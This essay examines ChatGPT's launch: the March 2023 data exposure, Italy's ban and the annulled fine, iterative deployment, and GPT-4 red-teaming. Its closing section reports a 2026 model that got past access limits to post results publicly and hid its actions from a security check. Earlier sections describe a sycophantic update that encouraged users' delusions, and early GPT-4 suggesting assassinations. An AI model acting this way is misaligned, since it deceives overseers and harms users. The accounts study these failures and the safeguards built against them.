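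On 11 April, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty for security flaws in its systems. Rewards ranged from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones, and the company Bugcrowd handled the submissions, according to SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program*. Hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours, Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*. The quick response suggests that people with the right skills had been available and that OpenAI could have benefited from paying them earlier.

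The bounty excluded problems with the model's behaviour, which OpenAI said "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program*, 2023). The distinction is reasonable, since an engineer can often repair a security flaw directly, while a harmful answer may require retraining the model. But OpenAI ran a contest for reports of bad answers when it launched ChatGPT, and did not offer rewards for finding faults in the website that stored users' conversations until April 2023.

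### Was this a failure of preparation?

The testing that staff described to Heaven concerned what ChatGPT might write, and even perfect red-teaming of the model would not have found a fault in redis-py. OpenAI's preparation for running a website also matters, because protecting users includes keeping their conversations private.

In its defence, ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault. The chance of seeing a rare error at least once is

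$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

- $P$ is the probability that the test reveals the error.
- $p$ is the probability of the error in a single request.
- $n$ is the number of requests in the test.

If the error occurs once in ten million requests, a test with 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of triggering it. A website that handles 50 million requests a day has more than a 99% chance of triggering it on any given day.

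OpenAI described a different Redis problem that testing had missed for a similar reason. In an incident report dated 15 March, probably 2023 though no year is given, OpenAI wrote that it had moved ChatGPT to a new Redis cluster with the wrong connection limit. It had tested the cluster on a private copy of the site (staging) and on a small part of the live service (a canary), and had sent data to the old and new clusters in parallel, but none of these tests used enough connections to reach the limit. If the year is right, this happened five days before the data exposure.

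Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whether OpenAI should have noticed the exposure sooner. One asked why it had taken nine hours and whether the company had engineers on call overnight. Another replied that ordinary monitoring might show more errors without revealing that users were getting each other's data, and that detecting this would have required an automatic test that repeatedly signed in and checked for specific expected text. The same commenter estimated that round-the-clock cover by reliability engineers would cost at least $1 million a year in salaries. Someone else suggested a cheaper option, having support staff watch Twitter, Reddit and official channels and wake an engineer if needed.

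The difficulty of testing under heavy load only partly explains what happened. Much as a red-teamer would, drago-balto reproduced the fault with a short program that cancelled a request at the right moment, without needing millions of users. A later version added a delay of a tenth of a second in each direction, which made that moment easy to hit. OpenAI would still have had to think of testing cancelled requests, but the library's users had been discussing the danger publicly since December.

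OpenAI could also have protected users without knowing about this bug. It later added a check that data belonged to the right user, which guards against many faults, including mistakes in OpenAI's own code. Not having this check earlier is harder to excuse than the bug, because showing one customer another's data is a well-known danger for any service that stores data for multiple customers.

Some commenters objected to OpenAI opening its explanation with "a bug in an open-source library". The library's licence gives no guarantee that the software works, so OpenAI was responsible for the product it built with the library. Others replied that naming the library was useful and did not shift the blame. Companies using redis-py did need to know to upgrade, and OpenAI apologised for failing its users.

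The expectation of a small audience may explain why OpenAI launched in November without a more robust system, but it explains less about the data exposure in March. ChatGPT had a database outage on 20 February that affected all of OpenAI's models, according to *Postmortem*, a post on the company's forum. IsDown's *Missing conversation history in ChatGPT* (2023) records that many users could not see their chat histories for about eight hours on 8 March. These incidents may have been unrelated to redis-py, but they were signs that the service was under strain.

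OpenAI had begun selling subscriptions less than seven weeks before the exposure, so it also had to protect customers' names, addresses and card details. A company can reasonably release an unfinished chatbot to learn how people use it, but it does not need to take their payment details before checking that its website keeps each customer's data separate.

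## Italy's temporary ban and the annulled fine

On 30 March 2023, ten days after the data exposure, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company responded by blocking Italian users from ChatGPT and telling the authority it was willing to cooperate.

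Press reports about the exposure had prompted the Garante to investigate, but most of its complaints concerned faults that had existed since the launch. It listed them in its final decision on the case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024):

- OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
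- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it required them to be at least 13.

### How ChatGPT returned to Italy

On 3 April OpenAI told the Garante it was willing to meet, and its executives spoke to the authority's board by video two days later. On 11 April the board set nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The board would suspend the ban once OpenAI met the seven conditions due by 30 April. The table combines two similar conditions about objecting to the use of data.

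| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it used personal data for training | 30 April | Published a privacy policy that covered training |
| Show people the privacy notice before they registered | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Provided online forms |
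| Correct false information about people, or delete it if correction was impossible | 30 April | Took requests by email or form while it researched corrections |
| Stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" |
| Ask users their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Refused under-13s and asked older minors to confirm a parent's consent |
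| Introduce real age verification | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired the age-checking company Yoti |
| Run an information campaign, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a short campaign without agreeing the content |

On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of the month.

A ten-year-old could get past the new age question by typing an earlier year of birth. OpenAI made this harder for Italian users by bringing in Yoti, which could estimate a person's age from a selfie, scan an identity document or check a credit card. OpenAI reported an error of 1.79 years for the selfie method, so some 12-year-olds would probably still have passed as 13.

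Correcting false answers was harder still, because a language model has no file on each person that staff can edit. OpenAI told the Garante that it tried to correct an error with further training and, if that failed, stopped ChatGPT from giving out any of the person's information.

### What the law required before launch

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and that the law began to apply only when Europeans discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante replied that whether the GDPR applied depended on the company's intention to offer the service, not on the public discovering it. It reasoned that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and available in Europe from the first day, so the GDPR had applied since 30 November 2022, even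 though OpenAI called the release a research preview.

A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, including the person's consent, a contract with that person, and the company's legitimate interests. A company relying on legitimate interests can use data without asking, unless people's rights outweigh its reasons. People can also object to this use. The company must choose its legal basis before it starts using the data and be able to prove that it did.

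OpenAI and its outside lawyers began writing their assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a draft on 24 February, twelve weeks after the launch. At a hearing in 2024, OpenAI said that when ChatGPT launched, its privacy notice already named legitimate interest as the ground for improving the service. But the Garante found no proof that the company had chosen a ground for training before the launch. It left the Irish regulator to decide whether legitimate interest was a valid ground.

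Transparency means that people must be able to find out, in plain language, what a company does with their data. On the day of the ban, OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and people registering could not read it before entering their details. The policy mentioned improving services and conducting research, but the Garante thought ordinary readers would not understand this to mean training an AI model. Since the launch, a pop-up had warned users that trainers might review their conversations. The Garante welcomed the pop-up as an addition to a proper privacy notice but did not consider it a replacement for one.

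People who had never used ChatGPT received no notice. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for its models' initial training came from public sources, such as Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. OpenAI could therefore have trained its models on a page naming the members of a local choir, even if none of them had heard of the company.

In its defence, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and other publications about its work. The Garante answered that this was hard to reconcile with the company's claim that it had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular. It argued that the public had little reason to read OpenAI's research if the company had been working in a small, specialised field.

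**Protection of children.** A company must build suitable safeguards into its service from the start. OpenAI did nothing at registration to enforce the parental-permission rule in its terms. It argued that neither the GDPR nor Italian law required age verification, and that its refusal training and filters protected users of all ages. The Garante accepted that Europe had no agreed standard for checking age, but said OpenAI still needed some form of check.

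This finding is more open to dispute than the one about legal basis. The Garante relied on general duties to protect data and on the permission rule in OpenAI's terms. It dropped a charge under the GDPR's specific rule on children's consent because OpenAI's legal ground for providing the service was a contract.

A company must report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A user alerted OpenAI at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, almost seven hours after the main exposure began. OpenAI notified Ireland's regulator of the breach on 23 March, within the deadline. It reported that the breach might have affected 440 people in Italy, and assumed that the Irish regulator would share the information.

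But OpenAI did not set up its Irish company until the next day. Without an establishment in the EU, it had to notify the authority in every EU country where users were affected. It failed to do so, though this was much less serious than hiding the breach would have been. OpenAI also emailed the users who might have been affected and published an explanation on 24 March.

**Accuracy.** Companies must keep personal data correct and take reasonable steps to correct or delete errors for as long as they use the data. OpenAI argued that it had warned users about false answers since the launch and was improving its models. The Garante considered the problem unresolved but made no final finding on accuracy, and it passed that part of the case to Ireland.

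OpenAI therefore had to choose a legal basis, inform people and protect children by launch day. It could have written the assessment and the notices without any advance in AI, and websites commonly ask users their age. Preventing fabricated statements about people was much harder, and nobody had solved that problem.

### The €15 million decision

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November. The regulator treated the failures on legal basis, transparency and children's protection as connected and imposed a single fine for them.

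| Violation | When the Garante considered it complete | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proven legal basis, poor information and no age checks | 30 November 2022 | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to report the breach to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | €5,680,000 |

Only 60% of the total fine was for failures in preparing the launch. About 2% was for the data exposure that had led to the investigation, and that part was for failing to report the breach properly, not for the fault that caused it.

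More than a third of the fine concerned the information campaign. OpenAI had arranged an interview with Murati in the newspaper La Repubblica, bought space in that paper and La Stampa on a single day, and put up a web page. It also proposed an educational video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it beforehand and that such a brief campaign would miss most of the public. OpenAI replied that it had no marketing department and had acted in good faith with little time. It later offered to run radio and television messages and said it was willing to start again.

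In its final decision, the Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI would have had to explain how ChatGPT used people's data and how they could object to that use or ask the company to delete the data.

The total fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2023, which was just over $1 billion. The GDPR's maximum for the more serious violations was 4% of revenue, or about €38 million. OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within 60 days.

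OpenAI denied that it had been negligent. It said that it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, had neither planned nor expected to run a major consumer service, and had moved quickly to improve its practices as ChatGPT grew. The Garante rejected this defence and called the negligence serious. In its view, a company has to comply with the GDPR before it processes personal data, however popular it expects the service to be. It considered it evidence of negligence in itself that OpenAI had decided to deal with the GDPR only after ChatGPT became successful.

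### Why the Court of Rome annulled it

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. On 21 March 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurer guarantee for the full amount, which it did that May. OpenAI's appeal had already suspended the order to run a campaign, according to the court's later judgment.

The case turned on the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule. When a company's data processing affects people in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main or only EU establishment normally takes the lead. If the company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act in its own country. OpenAI acquired one while the Italian case was in progress:

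- **24 March 2023:** OpenAI sets up a company in Ireland.
- **26 January 2024:** The Garante opens formal proceedings.
- **15 February 2024:** The Irish regulator recognises the company as OpenAI's EU establishment.
- **2 November 2024:** The Garante adopts its decision.

The Garante believed it could still punish violations completed before 15 February 2024 and had to send only continuing ones to Ireland, so it gave each violation a completion date. It sent Ireland the question of accuracy and the question of whether legitimate interest could justify training.

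Judge Damiana Colla rejected this distinction on 18 March 2026. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. According to the opinion, if a company gains a main establishment in Europe before an authority has made a final decision, the pending case moves to the country of that establishment. The Garante should therefore have handed over the whole file in February 2024.

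The Garante had pointed to a passage describing the issues as "mainly" about continuing violations, but Colla reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also objected that, under the Garante's approach, an authority or court would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew who had the power to decide the case, and two authorities could each end up with part of the same case. Other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

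OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, including challenges to each violation and to the size of the fine. Colla accepted the one about jurisdiction and did not examine the other nine, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. She wrote that the Garante had legitimately opened its proceedings in January 2024. Her judgment annulled the November 2024 decision but not the emergency ban.

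Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged violations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expected the Irish regulator to take them up. But the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. For example, the duty to report the breach expired a day before the Irish company existed. If they are right, no authority can punish the failure to report the breach.

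Christakis and Monga have identified a gap in the court's ruling, which explained why Italy had lost jurisdiction over the case but not how Ireland could judge completed violations. They also warn that the court's reasoning would let other companies escape national investigations. A dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek gained one just before any of them issued a fine, every pending case might have to move. The court's rule is simpler to apply than the Garante's, but it gives companies some control over who judges them.

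In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Christakis and Monga thought the question might need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

### What other authorities did

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. By March 2026, Italy's authority was still the only one in the EU to have published a final decision on the launch period.

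The European Data Protection Board set up a task force in April 2023 to coordinate these efforts. Its report, published in May 2024, contained only preliminary views. The Garante summarised the part about accuracy in its decision. The task force noted that OpenAI trained its models to produce probable text, which was not necessarily accurate, but that users were likely to take the answers as true. It therefore said OpenAI needed to explain how unreliable the answers could be. Such warnings would help OpenAI meet its duty of transparency but would not release it from its duty of accuracy.

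OpenAI's warnings helped it win the Walters defamation case in Georgia, but under the task force's reading of European law, the company would still have to take steps to make ChatGPT's statements about people accurate.

Outside Europe, South Korea fined OpenAI over the March exposure, and Canadian privacy authorities opened a joint investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry, which was under way when Willner stepped down.

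### Skipped compliance or overreach?

OpenAI's own timeline is the strongest evidence that it had skipped basic compliance. It began its legal assessment six weeks after the launch, and made most of the changes the Garante wanted within 17 days of receiving the conditions. If it could write a notice and provide objection forms that quickly under pressure, it could have done so before the November launch.

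The Cross-Border Data Forum essay questioned the size of the fine but still described "a clear disregard for basic data protection requirements" at launch. The essay also credited the ban with forcing OpenAI to make changes it would not have made voluntarily.

There is also a case that the Garante went too far. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and all of them lost access after a breach that might have exposed the data of 440 of them. OpenAI had already repaired the fault and said it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their data rights since the launch. The Garante could have set the same conditions and deadlines without a ban. The fine also looks severe beside the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, which has been widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. More than a third of OpenAI's fine concerned a publicity campaign.

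The annulment is weaker support for this argument than it appears. Colla criticized the Garante for keeping the case after February 2024, when Ireland had become the lead authority. The Garante could impose the ban without waiting for another country because OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time.

The small number of people affected by the breach is a better objection, but it applies to only one of the Garante's grounds for the ban. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody minded, because people who did not know OpenAI had their data could hardly object to its use. The ban was a blunt way to deal with missing notices and paperwork, but it produced quick results.

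OpenAI's low forecast of ChatGPT's use is also a weaker excuse here than it was for the size of its trust-and-safety team, because OpenAI had already trained the model on text about a vast number of people. It needed a legal basis for using their data and owed them an explanation, even if hardly anyone used the chatbot.

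## Whether public release works as a safety method

The Garante held that OpenAI should have met its legal duties before anyone used ChatGPT. OpenAI believed it could do some safety work only after release. In the launch post, it called ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment", a policy of releasing systems in stages and learning about their risks from use. It wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and that it would apply lessons from ChatGPT to more capable systems.

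### OpenAI's argument

The argument for public release begins with the limits of testing. Leike told Heaven that nobody could foresee everything that would happen after a release. Schulman, for example, was surprised by how many people quizzed ChatGPT about politics. Heather Frase, an outside researcher at Georgetown University who tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, agreed that "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment", according to CSET's *OpenAI's red team*.

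Altman made a broader case under oath on 16 May 2023, when Senator Christopher Coons asked him how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman said OpenAI wanted people to gain experience with AI systems while the systems were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect", so that lawmakers and institutions would have time to understand the technology and decide what rules it needed. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly.

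The hearing itself supported his point about giving society time. Senator Josh Hawley said it could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness".

But a public release can also leave society with less time, by pushing rival companies to move faster. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters how the release might affect competition between AI developers. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports their prediction that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI added that, in its recent releases, quiet publicity had limited effect when a product gave people new abilities that were easy to use. OpenAI did not name ChatGPT there, but ChatGPT, launched as a "low-key research preview", fits that description.

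OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, tied the policy to a theory of how AI will develop. The company wrote that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, which developers could prepare for only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and developers could learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI wrote that, on this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test" because people judged it according to which kind of progress they expected.

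That description leaves out critics who expect gradual progress but still think OpenAI should have had a working tool for banning abusers before it opened ChatGPT to everyone. The failures of ChatGPT's first months had little to do with how human-level AI will arrive.

Altman also told the senators that a system had to "meet a bar of safety" before release. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adler said that a company learns from deploying a system, but that deploying it might sometimes be irresponsible "even if it offers you valuable evidence". Iterative deployment does not determine where to set the bar. The team had asked whether ChatGPT was better than the language models already available.

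Adler explained how competition can lower a bar of this kind. When another developer allowed a use without some safeguard, OpenAI considered that when deciding whether to allow it too. A company can reason that offering something risky adds little risk if a rival already offers it. The rival can then reason the same way about the company's next decision.

### The feedback contest

Users could report bad answers and filter mistakes through the chat page, and until the end of 2022 they could also enter their reports in a contest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) allowed up to twenty winners, each receiving $500 in API credits, for a total of at most $10,000. OpenAI later offered twice that amount for a single exceptional security flaw.

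Three OpenAI employees were to judge the entries during January 2023. They would give equal weight to three qualities:

- what the entry revealed about harms that could occur in ordinary use
- whether it was new or improved OpenAI's understanding of the system
- whether it suggested ways for OpenAI to hear from a wider range of people

These criteria were sensible because they favored people who noticed dangerous medical advice over people who put time into inventing a jailbreak. But three judges could read only a limited number of entries. If 1% of the first million users had sent one entry each, every judge would have had to score about 450 entries per working day. The actual number of entries may have been far lower.

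OpenAI does not appear to have published the contest's winners, the number of entries or any change it made in response to an entry. Anyone could request the winners' names by email, but only within 60 days of the contest closing. The entries may still have been useful inside the company. OpenAI wrote on its *GPT-4* product page that it had used feedback from ChatGPT users to improve GPT-4's behaviour, but it did not separate contest entries from other feedback.

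Feedback is useful only if someone reads it and can act on it, and the trust-and-safety team was overstretched. Some users said they had reported the leaked conversation titles early and received no reply. Engineers were also scarce. Adler said that when he worked on product safety, OpenAI's early content filter was "really inaccurate". He improved it by adjusting the scores at which it flagged text. This was one of many small gains he had to pursue with "limited engineering".

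### Objections to learning in public

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history. The dispute concerned GPT-2, a 2019 language model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had at first withheld the full model because it feared misuse, then released a partial version and, months later, the full model. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as its example of the "outsized caution" that came with expecting a sudden leap.

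Brundage, who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, replied that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said none of OpenAI's caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He liked most of the statement but feared that this passage put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to be careful, and that without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger the company would "just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

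Brundage's account is more convincing, because he took part in the discussions and OpenAI offered no evidence about its motives in 2019. Some of his colleagues may have had other reasons. The dispute is relevant to ChatGPT because GPT-2 shows that OpenAI had once released a language model in real stages, as it later did with DALL·E 2.

Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. ChatGPT was only a small advance in ability, but it reached a much larger audience than earlier models, so it met that condition only if the change in audience is ignored.

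Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, objected that even a gradual release may expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has fixed it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

How many people a fault harms depends partly on how long the company takes to notice and repair it. A simple estimate is

$$H = \frac{m}{q} + \lambda N (d + t)$$

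- $H$ is the number of people affected before the repair.
- $m$ is the number of reports that staff need before they can recognise the fault.
- $q$ is the share of affected people who report it.
- $\lambda$ is the chance that the fault affects a given user on a given day.
- $N$ is the number of users.
- $d$ is the number of days that reports wait before anyone reads them.
- $t$ is the number of days needed for the repair.

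Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000 each day, one affected person in 20 reports it, staff need ten reports to see a pattern, and the repair takes a week.

| | 100,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Time until ten reports arrive | 20 days | About 5 hours |
| People affected by then | 200 | 200 |
| People affected during the repair | 70 | 7,000 |
| Extra people affected if reports wait ten days | 100 | 10,000 |

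The larger release reveals the fault much sooner and harms no more people before the fault is found. This advantage helps explain why Turley's team wanted feedback so quickly. But the larger release harms far more people while reports await review and engineers work on a repair, so a company that expects to be slow at reviewing reports or making repairs should start with a small audience.

The estimate also assumes that people recognise the fault. If nobody reports a convincing false answer, $q$ is zero and staff never learn of it, however many users there are.

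Marcus proposed to the senators an outside safety review before any widespread release, like the FDA's review of new medicines, and an agency that could withdraw a system afterwards. According to Hendrix, he argued that someone had to examine a product before a company offered it to a hundred million people. His plan kept the monitoring that OpenAI valued but would not have let the company decide alone when to release a system. It would also have delayed useful products, and a reviewer in 2022 would have had few established tests to rely on.

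### GPT-4's preparation

OpenAI prepared GPT-4 much more thoroughly than ChatGPT, or at least published far more about it. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for faults. It eventually worked with more than 50, in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. They tested early versions, then tested again after OpenAI made changes. On 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4's launch, staff ran adversarial tests on the release version.

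OpenAI admitted that it had chosen testers with a lot of education or industry experience, mostly from English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced which risks they looked for.

The company also changed how it trained refusals. The training for InstructGPT and ChatGPT had relied on a reward model fitted to human rankings. For some of GPT-4's training prompts, OpenAI added a second reward:

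1. Staff wrote a set of rules for judging an answer, much like a multiple-choice test. The choices might include a polite refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content and a safe answer.
2. A copy of GPT-4 read the answer and picked the choice that described it.
3. If the prompt asked for something harmful, the model in training earned a reward for refusing. If the prompt was known to be safe, it earned a reward for answering.

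OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar but harmless ones, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse these. A question about making a poison might become one about storing it safely. The method addressed both errors OpenAI had acknowledged in ChatGPT, refusing too little and refusing too much.

OpenAI published results in the GPT-4 system card, which it had not done for ChatGPT. On a standard set of prompts meant to elicit offensive text, GPT-4 wrote toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It handled sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5. It also scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding made-up claims when working from a supplied text.

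OpenAI did learn from deploying ChatGPT, as it had promised in the launch post. It used data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to fabricate less, and it built a test from real answers that had been flagged as false. It also drew many of its prompts for training refusals from real traffic, with users' consent.

It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from public use, because GPT-4 was a more capable model with new training methods, and OpenAI compared the finished model only with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also begun testing GPT-4 with outside experts more than three months before ChatGPT's release, though it never described similar testing for ChatGPT.

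### What a GPT-4 tester saw

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company used OpenAI's models, received early access to GPT-4 in August 2022 and asked to join the safety testing. He worked on it about 80 hours a week for two months. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, written just after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he judged that the project "wasn't up to par".

Labenz counted only about 30 testers, half of them actively involved, and most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave them little guidance or feedback. His count is lower than the system card's but does not contradict it, since he left before the testing ended and OpenAI could have recruited more people later.

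The first version of GPT-4 that Labenz tested would help with almost anything. When he posed as someone who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it still answered a question about killing as many people as possible. Labenz supported releasing GPT-4 because he expected it to do much more good than harm. He also warned OpenAI that it did not have the model under control and that a more powerful one might be too dangerous to release.

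He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for the launch, and the company would not tell him. He then spoke to a board member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. OpenAI removed him from the project for discussing it with outsiders. His removal may have influenced his account, but he also praised the company in the same essay.

Some of that praise was for ChatGPT. Labenz found it reassuring that OpenAI had released a weaker model first, and he thought its safeguards worked far better than those he had seen as a tester, despite the jailbreaks on the first day. He saw the launch as a deliberate test of OpenAI's safety training. Hao's account suggests that executives chose the date because of a rival. OpenAI may have had both motives, and a release made for commercial reasons can still produce useful lessons.

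While testing GPT-4 before its launch, Labenz got it to write messages that trick a particular person into giving up information. The same prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and a subtler version worked even then. Eight months of public use had not led OpenAI to fix a fault that a tester found before the launch. Labenz thought the company could have fixed it at modest cost but had not made it a priority.

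Another GPT-4 tester, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought such testing had to go further, according to Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had run ChatGPT publicly for more than two years and had far better tests than in 2022. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the chatbot endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

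User feedback was one likely cause of the flattery. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If someone asks about quitting a job to sell homemade candles, the model could call the plan brilliant or ask how they will pay the rent. Many people would give the first answer a thumbs up, so a model trained on those ratings learns to praise plans. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

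The company had run several checks before the update, and most of the results looked good:

- **Automatic tests.** The model did well, including on tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests.** Those that could stop a launch concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide.
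- **A trial with a small number of users.** They liked the new version, but the trial did not measure flattery in enough detail.
- **Testing by hand.** Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy before, but nobody explicitly raised it during these tests.

Testers were uneasy about the update but users liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had released the update to a small group first, as critics of ChatGPT's launch might have wished, but a small trial does not help if users like the fault.

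Public use revealed the problem quickly. Staff realised by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI had warned two years earlier, in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, that models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer and that this can worsen as models get larger. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". He described the chatbot as encouraging grand delusions and self-harm.

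Restoring the old version did not solve the wider problem. Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* describes a pattern of delusions that the April update made much worse but did not start. These users were unlikely to report a fault because they thought the conversations were going wonderfully. OpenAI would have had to look for signs of distress to find them, and it was not yet doing so.

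OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a launch even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases to let volunteers try new versions first. It also wrote that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen much less of a year earlier. That supports its view that a company cannot foresee every use. But the worries about attachment that Adler recalled from 2021 suggest OpenAI had some warning.

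### The model OpenAI paused in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI applied its method more carefully to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Only people inside the company could use it, and OpenAI monitored them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company still had to suspend access.

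Unlike earlier models, which usually gave up when they met a security restriction, this one kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. In one case, staff had told it to post some results only to an internal channel, but it got past the limits on its outside access and posted them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and hid what it was doing from a security check. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because they suited models that worked for shorter periods.

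OpenAI paused the model and used the incidents to write new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions, since each one can look harmless on its own. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user.

OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

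This is better evidence for iterative deployment than ChatGPT's launch, because OpenAI could watch a small group of users and withdraw the model before the public had it. The evidence still comes entirely from OpenAI, which gave no count of the incidents. Testing the safeguards on past failures also cannot show how they would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but the pause could not undo the leak, because other researchers had already seen the model's method and used it in their own work. The method was only a faster way to train a small language model, so the leak did little harm.
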